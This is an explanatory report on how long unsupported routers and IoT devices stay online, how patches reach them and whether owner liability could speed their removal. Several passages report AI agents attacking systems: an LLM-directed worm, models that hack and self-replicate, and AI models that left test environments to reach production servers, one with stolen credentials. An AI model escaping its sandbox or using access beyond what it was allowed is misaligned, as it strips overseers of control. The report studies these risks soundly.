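# How long end-of-life routers and IoT devices stay in use, and how fast new security incentives could change that

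## What end of life means and why the age of devices matters

A router connects a home or office network to the internet, and the devices behind it usually share a single public internet address. Routers made for small offices and homes are called SOHO routers. The Internet of Things, or IoT, consists of connected devices other than general-purpose computers and phones, such as cameras, video recorders and smart plugs. Millions of routers and IoT devices stay in use after their makers stop fixing security flaws in them. Criminals and state hackers break into such devices and combine them into botnets, which are groups of hijacked machines controlled by one operator.

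Each of these devices runs on firmware, the software its maker builds into it. The owner can change a password or switch off a feature, but usually only the maker can fix a mistake in the firmware, by publishing an update that the device downloads automatically or the owner installs. Age matters because these updates eventually stop. An old router often keeps working normally afterward, so the owner has no daily sign that anything has changed.

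### From sale to end of life

Manufacturers tend to retire a model in stages. On July 28, 2025, Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it would retire its ISR1100 and ISR1100X business routers (Cisco, 2025). The end of sale, the last day to order a new one, was July 28, 2026. Ordinary bug fixes stop a year later, but security fixes may continue until July 27, 2029. On July 31, 2031, all remaining support ends and the routers become what Cisco calls "obsolete".

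The most important date for an attacker is in 2029, when Cisco's planned security fixes end. A customer who ordered on the last possible day gets about three years of fixes, however long the router stays in use. The final two years of the schedule are easy to misread because a customer with a paid contract can still get technical help in 2030, although Cisco no longer plans to fix newly found vulnerabilities. Cisco may also sell remanufactured units, in limited numbers and in certain countries, until the last date of support, so a buyer in 2030 could get one of these routers from Cisco itself after its security updates have ended.

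Official definitions of end of life differ slightly. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a joint fact sheet from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a device as unsupported once its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or patches it. The FBI's own warning, *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025), adds the condition that the manufacturer has also stopped selling the product. For the Cisco routers, the end of sales and the end of updates were three years apart. Only the end of updates changes what an attacker can do, so "end of life" and "end of support" are best treated as the same point, after which the manufacturer no longer commits to security updates. The support period is the time before that point, when the manufacturer promises them.

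The FBI also says, as a rule of thumb, that routers dated 2010 or earlier probably no longer receive updates. This is far too lenient as a guide to which routers are safe. One Cisco router still on sale in the summer of 2026 will lose security support before the end of the decade.

### Four groups of devices

Whether someone can break into a particular router depends not only on its age but also on whether it has a known vulnerability, meaning a publicly described flaw, that nobody has fixed. Devices fall into four groups, according to whether they are still supported and whether they have a known vulnerability.

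| Group | State of its flaws | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and patched | No known flaw is open | Keep updates switched on |
| Supported but unpatched | A known flaw is open; the maker has issued a fix or may still do so | Install the fix |
| Unsupported, with a known flaw | A known flaw is open and the maker plans no new fix | Install the last update if it covers the flaw; otherwise replace or disconnect |
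| Unsupported, with none yet known | Nobody has published a flaw that the last update leaves open | Replace before someone does |

Attackers can break into a device in any row of the table through a weak password or a zero-day, which is a flaw the maker does not yet know about. Full patching therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it.

Devices move down the table when their owners do nothing. A patched router becomes unpatched when the maker publishes a fix that the owner doesn't install, and it becomes unsupported when its end-of-support date passes. An owner who never installed the maker's last update can still do so, but as CISA, FBI and NCSC point out, that update addresses only flaws identified by the time of its release. Volunteers write replacement firmware for some models, but installing it takes some skill, so for most people the realistic remedy is a new router.

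Unsupported devices with no known flaw are the easiest to overlook, because a scan for known vulnerabilities would not flag them. A count based on such scans therefore understates how many devices attackers could exploit in the future. These devices get no patches for new flaws, and they sit on the boundary of the network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* lists both among the reasons attackers target old equipment. A single newly disclosed flaw can expose every unit of a model, and the maker has no plan to fix it.

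The time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack on it may also be getting shorter. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and used a language model to direct it. They ran it on an isolated network seeded with common weaknesses. Working from published advisories, the worm exploited three flaws that were disclosed after the model's training data ended. Attacks of this kind would give owners of supported routers less time to install a patch, and would reach owners of unsupported routers, who won't get a patch, sooner.

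### What a hijacked router can and cannot do

A router is valuable to an attacker mostly because it has the internet address of an ordinary household or small firm. An attacker who controls the router can relay traffic through it, so that the traffic appears to come from the router's address instead of the attacker's. A fraud filter that would block a login from a rented server abroad is less likely to block one that appears to come from a nearby home. Such relays are called residential proxies, and FBI (2026) guidance lists TV streaming devices and digital picture frames alongside routers among the equipment whose addresses these proxy networks use.

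In its 2025 warning, the FBI described criminals doing this with end-of-life routers that had remote administration turned on. They used a new variant of TheMoon, malware first found on routers in 2014. Criminals would have little reason to keep using this family of malware for eleven years if it could no longer infect devices.

Such networks can be useful even when they are small. The Polish report *Konieczna wymiana routerów. Nowy botnet atakuje urządzenia D-Link* (Karas, 2026) says that in June 2026 security researchers at Qianxin XLab described a botnet, AryStinger, that had turned a little over 4,300 routers into relays. With millions of old devices in use, keeping botnets from finding a few thousand is much harder than it first looks.

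A hijacked router also gives an attacker its owner's bandwidth, and many thousands of home connections sending traffic at once can overwhelm a website. The attacker can also use the router to try to break into the computers behind it. CISA, FBI and NCSC warn that state hackers use unsupported edge devices to get into modern networks whose other equipment is fully supported. In July, Vargas (2026) reported in *Russian hackers keep finding their way into critical networks through neglected routers* that Russian state-backed hackers had reached critical infrastructure networks this way.

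Routers have little computing power, which limits what an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) could do with one. The Cisco business routers above have 4 or 8 gigabytes of memory, and many home routers have less than one gigabyte. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models whose weights anyone can download could copy themselves to other machines. The smaller models ran on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest needed two newer H100s.

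The smallest of those models has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each usually reduces quality somewhat and still leaves 13.5 gigabytes, more than the total memory of the better Cisco router. Spreading one model over hundreds of hijacked routers looks unpromising too, because the pieces would have to exchange results over home connections for every word of output. Models of a given ability will probably get smaller, but the memory in routers already in use will stay the same.

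In Guan and colleagues' worm experiment, the model ran on captured machines with graphics processors, while weaker devices extended the worm's reach and sent their queries back to those machines. Old routers would therefore help an AI agent in much the same ways as they help a human criminal, by hiding where its traffic starts and giving access to whatever is behind them, but the agent would have to run its model elsewhere. Removing every vulnerable router from the internet would take away that cover and access but would not affect the data centres where a rogue agent might run.

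### Liability for the owners of hijacked equipment

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, suggested a way to make owners care, in two sentences of a long essay titled *d/acc: one year later*. D/acc stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Big Think explains this as speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that add to the danger, without making everyone depend on a single authority.

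Buterin considered which regulation he would support if the risk from AI were high and superintelligence were perhaps only five years away. His first answer was legal liability. He preferred to put it on the users of AI systems, because they decide what a system does, but he granted that a user may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe. Deployers and developers are easier to find and have more money. He then turned to other parties who "are more guaranteed to be well-resourced".

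CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks* quotes the passage in the original English. The "owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over", for instance by hacking, would be liable if the AI did this while carrying out "some catastrophically harmful action". This liability is meant to create "a very broad incentive to do the hard work" of securing the world's infrastructure, especially in computing and biology.

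The passage does not mention routers, though "any equipment" would seem to include a home router that relayed an AI's traffic. Liability arises only from a catastrophe, so an owner whose camera took part in an everyday botnet attack would owe nothing. The remark about resources also fits a data-centre operator better than a household with a ten-year-old router. Applying the proposal to old consumer devices is therefore a stretch, but the wording allows it. Read that way, the proposal would be one example of a hardening incentive, meaning a rule, liability or payment that gives makers, owners or internet providers a reason to secure, replace or disconnect devices.

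Within days, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *AI #99* (2025) that if one party releases a rogue AI and it takes over someone else's computer, the computer's owner has to pay instead of the party that released it. He asked readers to imagine pursuing everyone whose virus-infected computer had joined a botnet, and feared that the rule would punish people for owning connected equipment at all. He conceded that the incentives work, and could picture compulsory insurance that required owners to install AI monitoring. The fairness objection is strongest for owners of supported devices who never heard of the patch they were missing, and for anyone hit by a zero-day. It is weaker for owners who saw the maker's end-of-support notice but still kept an exposed device, one that answers connections from the public internet, for years afterward.

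How urgent this is depends on forecasts of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. In his essay, Buterin estimates that superintelligence is five to fifty years away. *Vitalik Buterin Sounds Alarm* (Shibu, 2025) attributes to him the view that general AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, but the essay gives those figures as the argument of his critics in AI safety. Buterin also calls liability a temporary stopgap because, he argues, what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Liability would therefore have to take hold quickly to be useful.

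AI systems have already broken into other people's equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes an OpenAI model that left its test environment and reached the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, partly by using stolen credentials. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found that its model Claude had also reached production infrastructure.

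Owner liability could work faster than security rules for new products, several of which already exist. Those rules take effect only as new devices replace old ones in the installed base, which is the stock of all devices in use, whatever their age. An owner who fears a bill could unplug an old router the same day. Many might not, because a penalty that depends on a future catastrophe is easy to ignore, and unplugging the router would mean losing a working internet connection.

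The reduction would also have to be very large. If ten million devices were open to attack and 99 percent of them disappeared, the remaining 100,000 would still be enough for more than twenty botnets the size of AryStinger. If such an incentive began today, in December 2026, when would the number of vulnerable devices have fallen that far?

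## How long routers and connected devices stay in use

How quickly new security incentives could reduce the number of end-of-life routers in use depends first on how long people keep their equipment. If the average router lasted three years, most of today's unsupported routers would be gone by 2030 whatever the law required, but if it lasted fifteen, many would still be running in 2040.

Nobody keeps a register of routers or cameras like the ones governments keep for cars, which show roughly how old the cars on the road are and when owners scrap them. The evidence on a device's service life, the time from its first use to its last, is therefore indirect and comes from internet scans, surveys of buyers and the spread of new Wi-Fi generations.

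### Unsupported devices that were still online

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) made the largest dedicated count in *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices*; a journal version followed in 2024. They took the end-of-life models listed on the D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear websites and looked them up weekly in ZoomEye, a search engine that scans the internet and records which devices respond. They began on June 23, 2020 with 287 D-Link models. On November 7 they added the other two makers and a longer D-Link list, which brought the total to 894 models. The last of the 39 searches was on May 10, 2021.

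That search returned 2,166,088 active devices. They belonged to only 159 of the 894 models, so most retired models had no visible units left. Routers made up 1,108,846 of the devices and cameras 983,833. The remaining 73,409 were mostly gateways, with some wireless access points and print servers.

Of these devices, 293,478 belonged to 73 models that had been unsupported for more than five years. That is 14 percent of the total, but the total includes TP-Link devices, which could not be included in the five-year count because TP-Link gives no end-of-life dates. D-Link accounted for 1,272,156 active devices and Netgear for few, so the share among devices with a known date was about 23 percent.

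A single model, the D-Link DSL-2640B, accounted for 125,907 of the 293,478 devices. D-Link had stopped supporting it in May 2013, eight years earlier. The DIR-600 lost support in December 2010, and Wang and colleagues still found 31,507 of them online more than a decade later. However, they took the D-Link and TP-Link lists from the makers' American websites, and retirement dates can differ by region. Some owners in Brazil and Pakistan, which had the most active devices after the United States, may therefore have had support for longer than the American dates suggest.

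These numbers show that some devices last a very long time, but not how long the average device lasts, because a scan counts only devices that are still running. The 31,507 DIR-600 routers would be about 0.3% of those sold if D-Link sold ten million, but nearly a third if it sold a hundred thousand.

### Why the count stayed level

The list of models was fixed after November 2020, and the number of devices on it stayed about the same, although it would be expected to shrink as owners threw them away. Wang and colleagues suggest that people were still buying them. Forty of D-Link's end-of-life models were on sale on Amazon, and the researchers bought a DIR-818LW there in 2020, three years after its support had ended.

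A model's age is therefore a poor guide to the age of a particular unit. The AryStinger botnet of June 2026 consisted mainly of DIR-850L and DIR-818LW routers, according to GajShield's *AryStinger Botnet Infected Thousands of D-Link Routers Worldwide*. The DIR-818LW had been unsupported for nine years by then, but a unit bought in the same year as the researchers' unit would have been only about six years old, and unsupported for its entire life.

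Continued sales are probably only part of the explanation. The full list ran for only six months. If owners kept these devices for another seven years on average and retired them at a steady rate, about 7 percent would have disappeared in those six months, a fall that noise in the search results could easily hide. Old records that ZoomEye had not yet cleared would also keep the count up. An average remaining life of only a year or two is harder to reconcile with the data unless new sales replaced nearly all the lost devices, because between a fifth and two fifths would have disappeared over the same period.

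An older scan suggests a similar pace. *Deployment Optimization of IoT Devices through Attack Graph Analysis* (2019) reports that the scan found about 540,000 devices with default passwords, and that 96 percent were still reachable four months later. Losing 4 percent every four months is about 12 percent a year, which implies a mean remaining life of around eight years. This is at best a rough check, because devices can drop out of such a scan while still in use, for instance when an owner puts up a firewall.

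### What scans miss and what they overcount

Wang and colleagues tested how reliable the search engines were. They picked ten models at random, took up to 500 ZoomEye results for each, and checked whether a device of that model was at the address. The confirmed share ranged from 24 percent for one camera to 70 percent for another. Adding up all ten models gives 1,893 confirmed devices out of 4,364, or 43 percent.

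The weekly searches also included a weaker check. It tested only whether something answered at the address, so a different device that had taken over the address would have passed. ZoomEye also released at most 10,000 detailed records, while one camera model had 179,806 listed devices, so the check may not have reached every device in the count. If the 43 percent held for the whole list, the 2.17 million would fall to about 940,000. The actual number of such devices that ZoomEye found is probably between these two figures, because the weekly check must have removed some dead addresses.

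The other search engines were often more accurate than ZoomEye but found far fewer devices. For one D-Link camera, BinaryEdge listed 84 units, Shodan 213 and ZoomEye 8,486. Correcting for accuracy reduced these counts to an estimated 56, 118 and 2,003. Someone using only Shodan would have concluded that almost none of these cameras were still in use.

Later researchers had the same problem. *Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices* (Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues, 2024) used its own scans from December 2023 and found that some Shodan records no longer matched what was at the address. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025), which counted industrial controllers, warns that results include honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers. *Identifying systemic cyber-security weaknesses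 in Internet-facing OT and consumer IoT networks* (Yaben Lopezosa, 2026) estimates that noise of various kinds makes up a fifth of the results in the literature on industrial equipment.

All of that inflates the count, but scans probably miss many more devices than they overcount. They detect only devices exposed to the internet, so they miss a camera behind a home router unless somebody has opened a path to it. Many home routers don't respond to unsolicited connections either. *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026) notes that even a device that responds may not reveal what it is, because it hides its identifying text or sits behind other equipment that alters the reply.

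Most scans also cover only IPv4, the older system of internet addresses. The newer system, IPv6, has too many addresses to scan them all. *Analyzing IoT Hosts in the IPv6 Internet* (2023) reports about 34,000 IoT devices on IPv6, 150 times as many as a commercial scanning service had listed.

The 2021 count also depends on which makers Wang and colleagues chose. D-Link, which supplied well over half of the devices they counted, is not among the ten largest router brands in the United States, according to TelecomLead's *FCC Router Rules Shake U.S. Market*. Several of the top ten, such as Arcadyan, Askey and Sagemcom, make routers for internet providers to hand out. Wang and colleagues did not look for those, so their count mainly reflects equipment that people buy for themselves.

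The newer scans do not establish how old devices are. Yaben and colleagues report 675,896 neglected, obsolete or abandoned devices, but 424,961 of these were message servers that let anybody in without a password, a configuration fault that can also occur on a new machine. The clearest case of old hardware in their data is 60,411 routers of a deprecated type. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, used ZoomEye again and found 1.04 million active routers and cameras, from 181 models, that were open to attack even with their latest firmware. That is similar in scale to the 2021 count, but the two lists of models differ too much to show a trend.

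### Who replaces a home router

Scans provide little information about routers supplied by internet providers, which are the majority of routers in the United States. In a survey of 8,000 American households with internet service by the market research firm Parks Associates, 71 percent leased, bought or received their router from their provider (Beeson, 2025, *Most U.S. households now use ISP-supplied routers and gateways*). In the past, more households bought their own.

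The Parks figure of 71 percent includes both homes that lease a router from their provider and homes that bought one from it, so providers decide when to replace the router in fewer than 71 percent of homes. A provider can send out a newer model to replace a leased router whenever it likes, although someone at home still has to plug it in. If the household bought the router, the provider can only recommend a new one, and the old one stays in use until the customer replaces it.

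Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2025) asked about 2,000 American adults whether they had bought a router in the past 24 months, not counting rentals. Thirty-four percent had bought a standard router and 18 percent a mesh system, which uses several linked units to cover a home. Of the 802 people who had bought either, 48 percent had bought it directly from their internet provider.

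This survey also provides the closest figure to a replacement rate. The 802 buyers make up 40 percent of the sample and bought their routers over two years, which works out to 20 percent a year. If each purchase replaced one router, routers would last five years on average.

This estimate may be too short, because some purchases are additions or first routers for a new home, and people tend to remember a purchase as more recent than it was. Oddly, about two thirds of those who bought a mesh system said that they had also bought a standard router. The survey also leaves out rented routers that providers swapped, which could make the estimate too long. Consumer Reports did not ask how old the previous router was, which would have shown much better how long people keep their routers.

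Providers can speed up router replacement. Wi-Fi 7, the newest generation of Wi-Fi, began its commercial rollout in early 2024. Its share of American speed tests rose from 1.8 percent in early 2025 to 7.2 percent a year later, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla: U.S. dominates global WiFi 7*. In Canada, the share was 7.7 percent among customers of Telus's fibre service and 1.2 percent at Videotron. MobileSyrup attributes Canada's sudden rise to providers issuing their own Wi-Fi 7 routers. Customers of the two companies probably own similar phones, so most of the gap must come from their routers.

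Singapore has gone furthest in adopting Wi-Fi 7, at 25 percent. The government there promoted faster broadband, and providers bundled new routers with it, according to Computer Weekly's *Wi-Fi 7 gains ground but advanced Wi-Fi standards lag in Europe*.

Without a push of this kind, people tend to keep the devices they have. According to CircleID's *Wi-Fi 7 Adoption Is Accelerating*, broadband customers keep their routers unless they change provider. A commenter on the news site ISPreview had a three-year-old router that had received no updates since early the previous year, and saw no point in changing it unless it went wrong. Advice from a provider may not be enough either. When Yaben and colleagues reported vulnerable devices to Danish providers, those that replied had already contacted the customers concerned, but the devices were still online.

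### Wi-Fi generations as a clock

A router's Wi-Fi generation depends on its radio hardware, so a firmware update cannot turn a Wi-Fi 5 router into a Wi-Fi 6 one. The spread of a new generation is therefore a way to estimate how quickly owners replace their routers. It is a better measure than the spread of Wi-Fi security standards, which owners can sometimes change in the settings.

Ookla, which runs Speedtest, records the Wi-Fi generation used in each test. Some of its figures appear in press reports. TechRadar's *Millions at risk* covers the world, ISPreview's *UK Shows Strong Adoption of Latest Wi-Fi 6 and 7 Standards* (2026) covers Britain, and Tech.africa's *Africa still runs on Wi-Fi 4 and 2.4 GHz, Ookla finds* covers Africa. The American shares in the table come from TelecomLead and cover January 2025 to March 2026. The others are for the first quarter of 2026.

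| Share of Speedtest samples | Wi-Fi 4 or older | Wi-Fi 5 | Wi-Fi 6 or newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% | 28% | 65% |
| Britain | 14% | 39% | 47% |
| World | 33% | 38% | 29% |
| Africa | 49% | 34% | 17% |

The Wi-Fi 4 figure includes some people with newer routers. Wi-Fi 5 works only in the 5 GHz radio band, so a Wi-Fi 5 router falls back to Wi-Fi 4 whenever a phone connects at 2.4 GHz, as roughly two in five do. TechRadar's headline, which has one in three users stuck on routers with almost 20-year-old technology, therefore overstates the number. Wi-Fi 6 works in both bands, so the only safe distinction in this table is between routers up to Wi-Fi 5 and those with Wi-Fi 6 or later.

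Older phones can also make routers look older than they are, because a connection uses the newest Wi-Fi generation that both the phone and the router support. Worldwide, 61 percent of the Android tests came from phones capable of Wi-Fi 6 or newer, and the rest would register as older whatever router they used. If owners of old and new phones had equally modern routers, the 29 percent in the table would mean that about 46 percent of networks supported Wi-Fi 6 or newer. People with new phones probably have newer routers, so the real share should fall between those figures. More than half of the networks tested would therefore still use a generation that Wi-Fi 6 began to replace in 2019.

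The American figures allow a rough estimate of service life. Wi-Fi 6 routers went on general sale in 2019, and about six years later 35 percent of samples still came from older Wi-Fi generations. If every router sold since 2019 had been Wi-Fi 6, and owners replaced routers at random at a steady rate, the mean life would be just under six years. If instead every router lasted equally long, it would be about nine years. But shops and providers kept supplying Wi-Fi 5 routers for a while. Counting from early 2021 lowers the two estimates to about four and seven years.

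The same calculation for Britain gives eight to fourteen years, which is hard to believe. British homes may well keep routers longer, but part of the difference must come from providers continuing to issue old models. Another ISPreview commenter said that Virgin had sent out a Hub 4, a 2019 design without Wi-Fi 6, as an upgrade around the end of 2025. A speed test would count that router as old even though the household had just received it.

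The global trend is slower still. According to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, Wi-Fi 4 and 5 made up 89 percent of samples in early 2023 and about 72 percent three years later, losing about 7 percent of their share each year. People are still installing these older generations, so the fourteen-year router lifespan implied by that rate is probably too long. In Africa, Wi-Fi 5's share rose from 20 to 34 percent between 2022 and 2026, long after Wi-Fi 6 came out.

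The number of old routers, which is what matters to an attacker, can also stay steady while their share falls as more homes get Wi-Fi. Higher prices may slow replacement further. Computer Weekly reports that demand from AI data centres has raised the cost of memory and other components used in new routers.

### Cameras and business equipment

The evidence on cameras is weaker. All but one of the 983,833 unsupported cameras that Wang and colleagues found came from D-Link. Among D-Link's active devices, cameras outnumbered routers four to one, even though its list of retired models contained more routers than cameras. People want to watch their cameras' video remotely, so they are more likely to open cameras to the internet, where a scan can find them. The gap therefore probably has little to do with lifespan.

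No internet provider routinely replaces customers' cameras, and a new Wi-Fi generation gives owners little reason to replace them. Users expect connected devices to stay in use for about a decade on average, according to research cited in *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). That figure is an expectation rather than a measurement of actual use, and a camera that depends on its maker's servers may stop working when the maker shuts them down. But Kang and colleagues also point out that the phone apps for such devices often keep working after the maker has abandoned them, so a camera may stay in use after support ends.

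Large companies tend to plan their replacements. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects business access points that use Wi-Fi 6 and its extension 6E to be due for replacement around now, which suggests a cycle of about five to seven years. That fits Cisco's timetable for its ISR1100 routers, which ends all support five years after the last order. However, IDC was forecasting sales and did not measure the age of devices in use. Replacements are also sometimes late. Russian hackers, for example, found neglected routers in critical infrastructure networks. Small businesses such as dentists and corner shops may well use the same kind of router as households and replace it no more often.

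### A range for mean service life

An average of five to ten years in use seems defensible for home routers, with seven as a working figure. The lower end is based on the Consumer Reports survey and is consistent with the American Wi-Fi data, which give four to nine years depending on the assumptions. For the upper end, Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* says network hardware often stays in service for "six, eight or even ten years", but gives no measurement to support this. The British and global Wi-Fi data suggest more than ten years, but both count newly installed routers of old models as old routers.

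Most of the shorter figures are advice about when to replace a router. The internet provider All West recommends three to five years in *How Often Should You Replace Your Router*, and Hui Jun Tay, who led the Arizona State study, recommends four to five. People who follow such advice are unlikely to own the routers that end up in botnets.

We use the same range for cameras, although the evidence is thinner. Provider-supplied routers probably fall towards the short end and shop-bought ones towards the long end, because customers often get a new router when they change provider or upgrade their package. We infer this from how the market works, and nobody seems to have measured the difference.

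The evidence for this number is weak, though much depends on it. It doesn't include a study that follows a large sample of routers from purchase to disposal. The best survey covers one country, and the Wi-Fi data come from one company's speed tests. But many of the unsupported devices in the scans were in places like Brazil and Pakistan, where people may keep equipment longer.

The mean is also a poor guide to how long the oldest devices stay in use. If routers last seven years on average, nearly all of them could be gone after ten years, or a quarter could still be running. Some DIR-600 routers were still online a decade after D-Link stopped supporting them, which suggests that the second possibility is closer to the truth.

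## How many owners install available patches

A firmware fix often passes through several companies before it reaches a device, and it can stall at any of them. Makers therefore cause some of the delay that looks like carelessness by owners.

### The route a patch takes

Device makers write only part of their firmware and buy or borrow the rest. The settings page of many home routers runs on RomPager, a small web server from AllegroSoft. In 2002 AllegroSoft introduced a flaw into RomPager that let outsiders take control of the device. It fixed the flaw in 2005 and gave the new version to the makers that licensed its software. In December 2014 the security firm Check Point reported finding about 12 million devices online, in 189 countries, that still had the flaw.

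According to Check Point, before such a fix reaches a home, each maker must get the new component or repair the old one, build it into the firmware of every affected model, test the result and publish it. Someone must then install the firmware on each device. Check Point found at least 200 affected models, from D-Link, Huawei, TP-Link, ZTE and others, and suspected that they had all inherited the old RomPager from a chip supplier's development kit.

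Owners of some of these models had no patch to install for nine years. Security Affairs' *Misfortune Cookie flaw exposes more than 12 million SOHO routers* quotes a Check Point researcher who had just found the 2002 code in firmware produced in 2014, so an owner could have installed every update and still been vulnerable.

Device makers often take years to update the components in their firmware. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2022) found that third-party components in firmware were five years behind on average. In *AutoFirm* (2024), 80 percent of the reused software libraries took more than two years to get an update. Not every outdated component has an exploitable flaw, but makers are slow to fix known flaws too. *Evaluating the Future Device Security Risk Indicator for Hundreds of IoT Devices* (2022) found that the camera maker Axis took about 953 days on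 average to patch registered vulnerabilities.

One reason is that the people who wrote the firmware have often moved on. Schneier writes in *Router Security* that outside firms design most routers for the brands that sell them, and that the engineering teams then disband.

Makers can also misjudge which products a flaw affects. Digi, which makes networking equipment, investigated the RomPager flaw in 2014 and concluded that only certain versions were vulnerable. It later listed twelve of its product lines as affected, according to a notice from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. Tay and colleagues traced a 2017 Netgear flaw through the same process and listed fifteen affected models. The final disclosure mentioned ten of them. Netgear patched one and had declared six others end-of-life.

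Even when a patch exists, the announcement may not reach the people who need it. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, published a warning about a serious flaw on September 18, 2021, but according to Rapid7 it was still changing the list of affected versions on December 31. An owner who checked the list in September could have wrongly concluded that a camera was safe. Cashdollar (2025), in *Firmwhere?*, rediscovered a flaw in Vivotek cameras that had received an official identifier in 2019 but whose details nobody had published. Vivotek said its latest firmware fixed the problem, but for six years owners had heard almost nothing about the flaw and had little reason to update quickly.

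### An update that owners had to install twice

A case from this autumn shows how much can go wrong at the last stage, even when the maker responds quickly. CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) describes six flaws in RouterOS, the software on all routers from the Latvian company MikroTik. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, found the flaws with the help of two OpenAI models. By September 2 at the latest, attackers were combining two of them to take over routers. MikroTik announced the fix on September 3 and, for the first time, sent phone notifications to customers who had its app.

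Owners who updated immediately still had more updates to install. MikroTik's *Security* page says the September fix for one of the six flaws was incomplete on version 7 of the software, so owners running that version had to update again. On October 6, MikroTik announced a separate critical flaw in the router's web interface. The newest "stable" versions already had the fix, but customers on the slower-moving "long-term" versions had to wait for it. One customer asked in the company's forum, under *Important security update*, whether two long-term versions without a September patch were safe or had simply not been patched.

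Installing a patch usually ends with a restart, which cuts the internet connection for a minute or two. A household will barely notice, but a business may put off the update. During the restart, MikroTik's September versions also check for traces of a break-in and disable the changes they can identify.

A patch doesn't remove an attacker who already has access to the router. Dark Reading's *Lack of Patching Leaves 300,000 Routers at Risk for Attack* quotes MikroTik's 2021 warning that an update alone would not help customers whose passwords had been stolen in 2018. They also had to change the password and look for scripts they had not written. Counts of patched routers therefore include some that attackers still control.

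### Manual, automatic and remote updates

With manual updates, the owner has to hear about the patch, find the right version for the model and install it. Even professionals often fail to do this. *RPKI* (2024) examined software that network operators use to check whether other networks are entitled to the internet routes they announce. Operators have to update it by hand, and 41.2 percent of the installations had a severe flaw that had been public for more than a year. Companies in general do somewhat better. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites data from almost 300 companies, which took a median of 100 days to fix a vulnerability and 392 days to fix three quarters of them. Few households have anyone whose job is to install patches.

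With automatic updates, a device checks the maker's server for new firmware and installs it, often at night, without the owner having to act. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) drew on information about 200 IoT devices and concluded that commercial makers generally offer automatic updates, while open-source firmware projects typically do not. The lack of automatic updates is a drawback of the open-source firmware that some owners install on old routers.

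Automatic updates can't deliver a fix that the maker hasn't written. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) found that smart home devices moved to newer versions more slowly than ordinary computers, but could not determine how much of the delay came from owners rather than makers. The updates that makers did release often contained outdated components.

Firmware age also doesn't show whether owners have failed to install available patches. Fraunhofer ISI's *Smart speakers, wearables and sensors* reports that at the end of 2021 the firmware on connected devices was 689 days old in Germany and 930 days old across the EU, but some of those devices were surely running the newest version their maker had published. The study's author, Frank Ebbers, is wary of relying on automatic updates because it is unclear who would be liable if a faulty one broke something important, such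 as a portable heart monitor.

Patches reach routers fastest when the internet provider installs them. Many providers manage their customers' routers with TR-069, a standard that lets them change settings and install firmware remotely. Check Point noted in 2014 that providers with TR-069 could install the RomPager fix in bulk.

The consumer organisation Which? found a security flaw in the Smart Hub router supplied by the British provider EE and reported it to the company. EE fixed the flaw quickly and sent the new firmware to customers automatically. Customers didn't have to do anything, though they could check the version number if they wished. EE could do this because it had a direct connection to the routers and its own edition of the firmware. A maker selling through shops might have written the patch just as fast but then waited years for owners to install it.

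Since providers supply most American home routers, this could in principle protect the majority of households, but it also makes them dependent on the provider's diligence. Which?'s *Wireless routers* says that BT, which owns EE, and most other providers have no real update policy. Remote management can also create a weakness, because the router must listen for the provider's instructions. Check Point discovered the RomPager flaw while studying the port used for TR-069, which was the second most common open port it found on the internet. RomPager was the most common software answering on that port.

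### What owners say

Broadband Genie, a British price comparison site, has repeatedly asked internet users whether they have ever updated their router's firmware. ISPreview's *Survey Warns Many UK Broadband Routers Open to Security Threats* (2018) reports that 86 percent of 2,205 respondents never had. The figure was 89 percent of 3,045 respondents in early 2024 (ISPreview, *Survey Claims UK Internet Users Leave Broadband Routers Open to Hackers*, 2024) and 84 percent of 3,242 in 2025 (Stahie, *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?*, 2025). Insurance Business' *Brokers urged to address router security gaps in UK homes* presents the latest change as a five-point improvement, but the 2025 figure is only two points lower than the 2018 one.

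The 2018 survey also asked people their main reason for not changing anything on their router. 48 percent didn't know why they would need to, and 34 percent didn't know how. The question covered passwords and other settings as well as firmware.

The 84 percent figure reflects what owners did, so it doesn't show how many British routers are unpatched. An EE customer whose router updated itself overnight could truthfully answer "never". Owners may not be able to find out whether their router has been patched. Even Which? says it often can't identify when a router model last received an update.

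The surveys are more useful for measuring how many owners install updates when makers leave it to customers. About one owner in six has ever done so, and the share who do it regularly must be smaller.

### Measured patch rates

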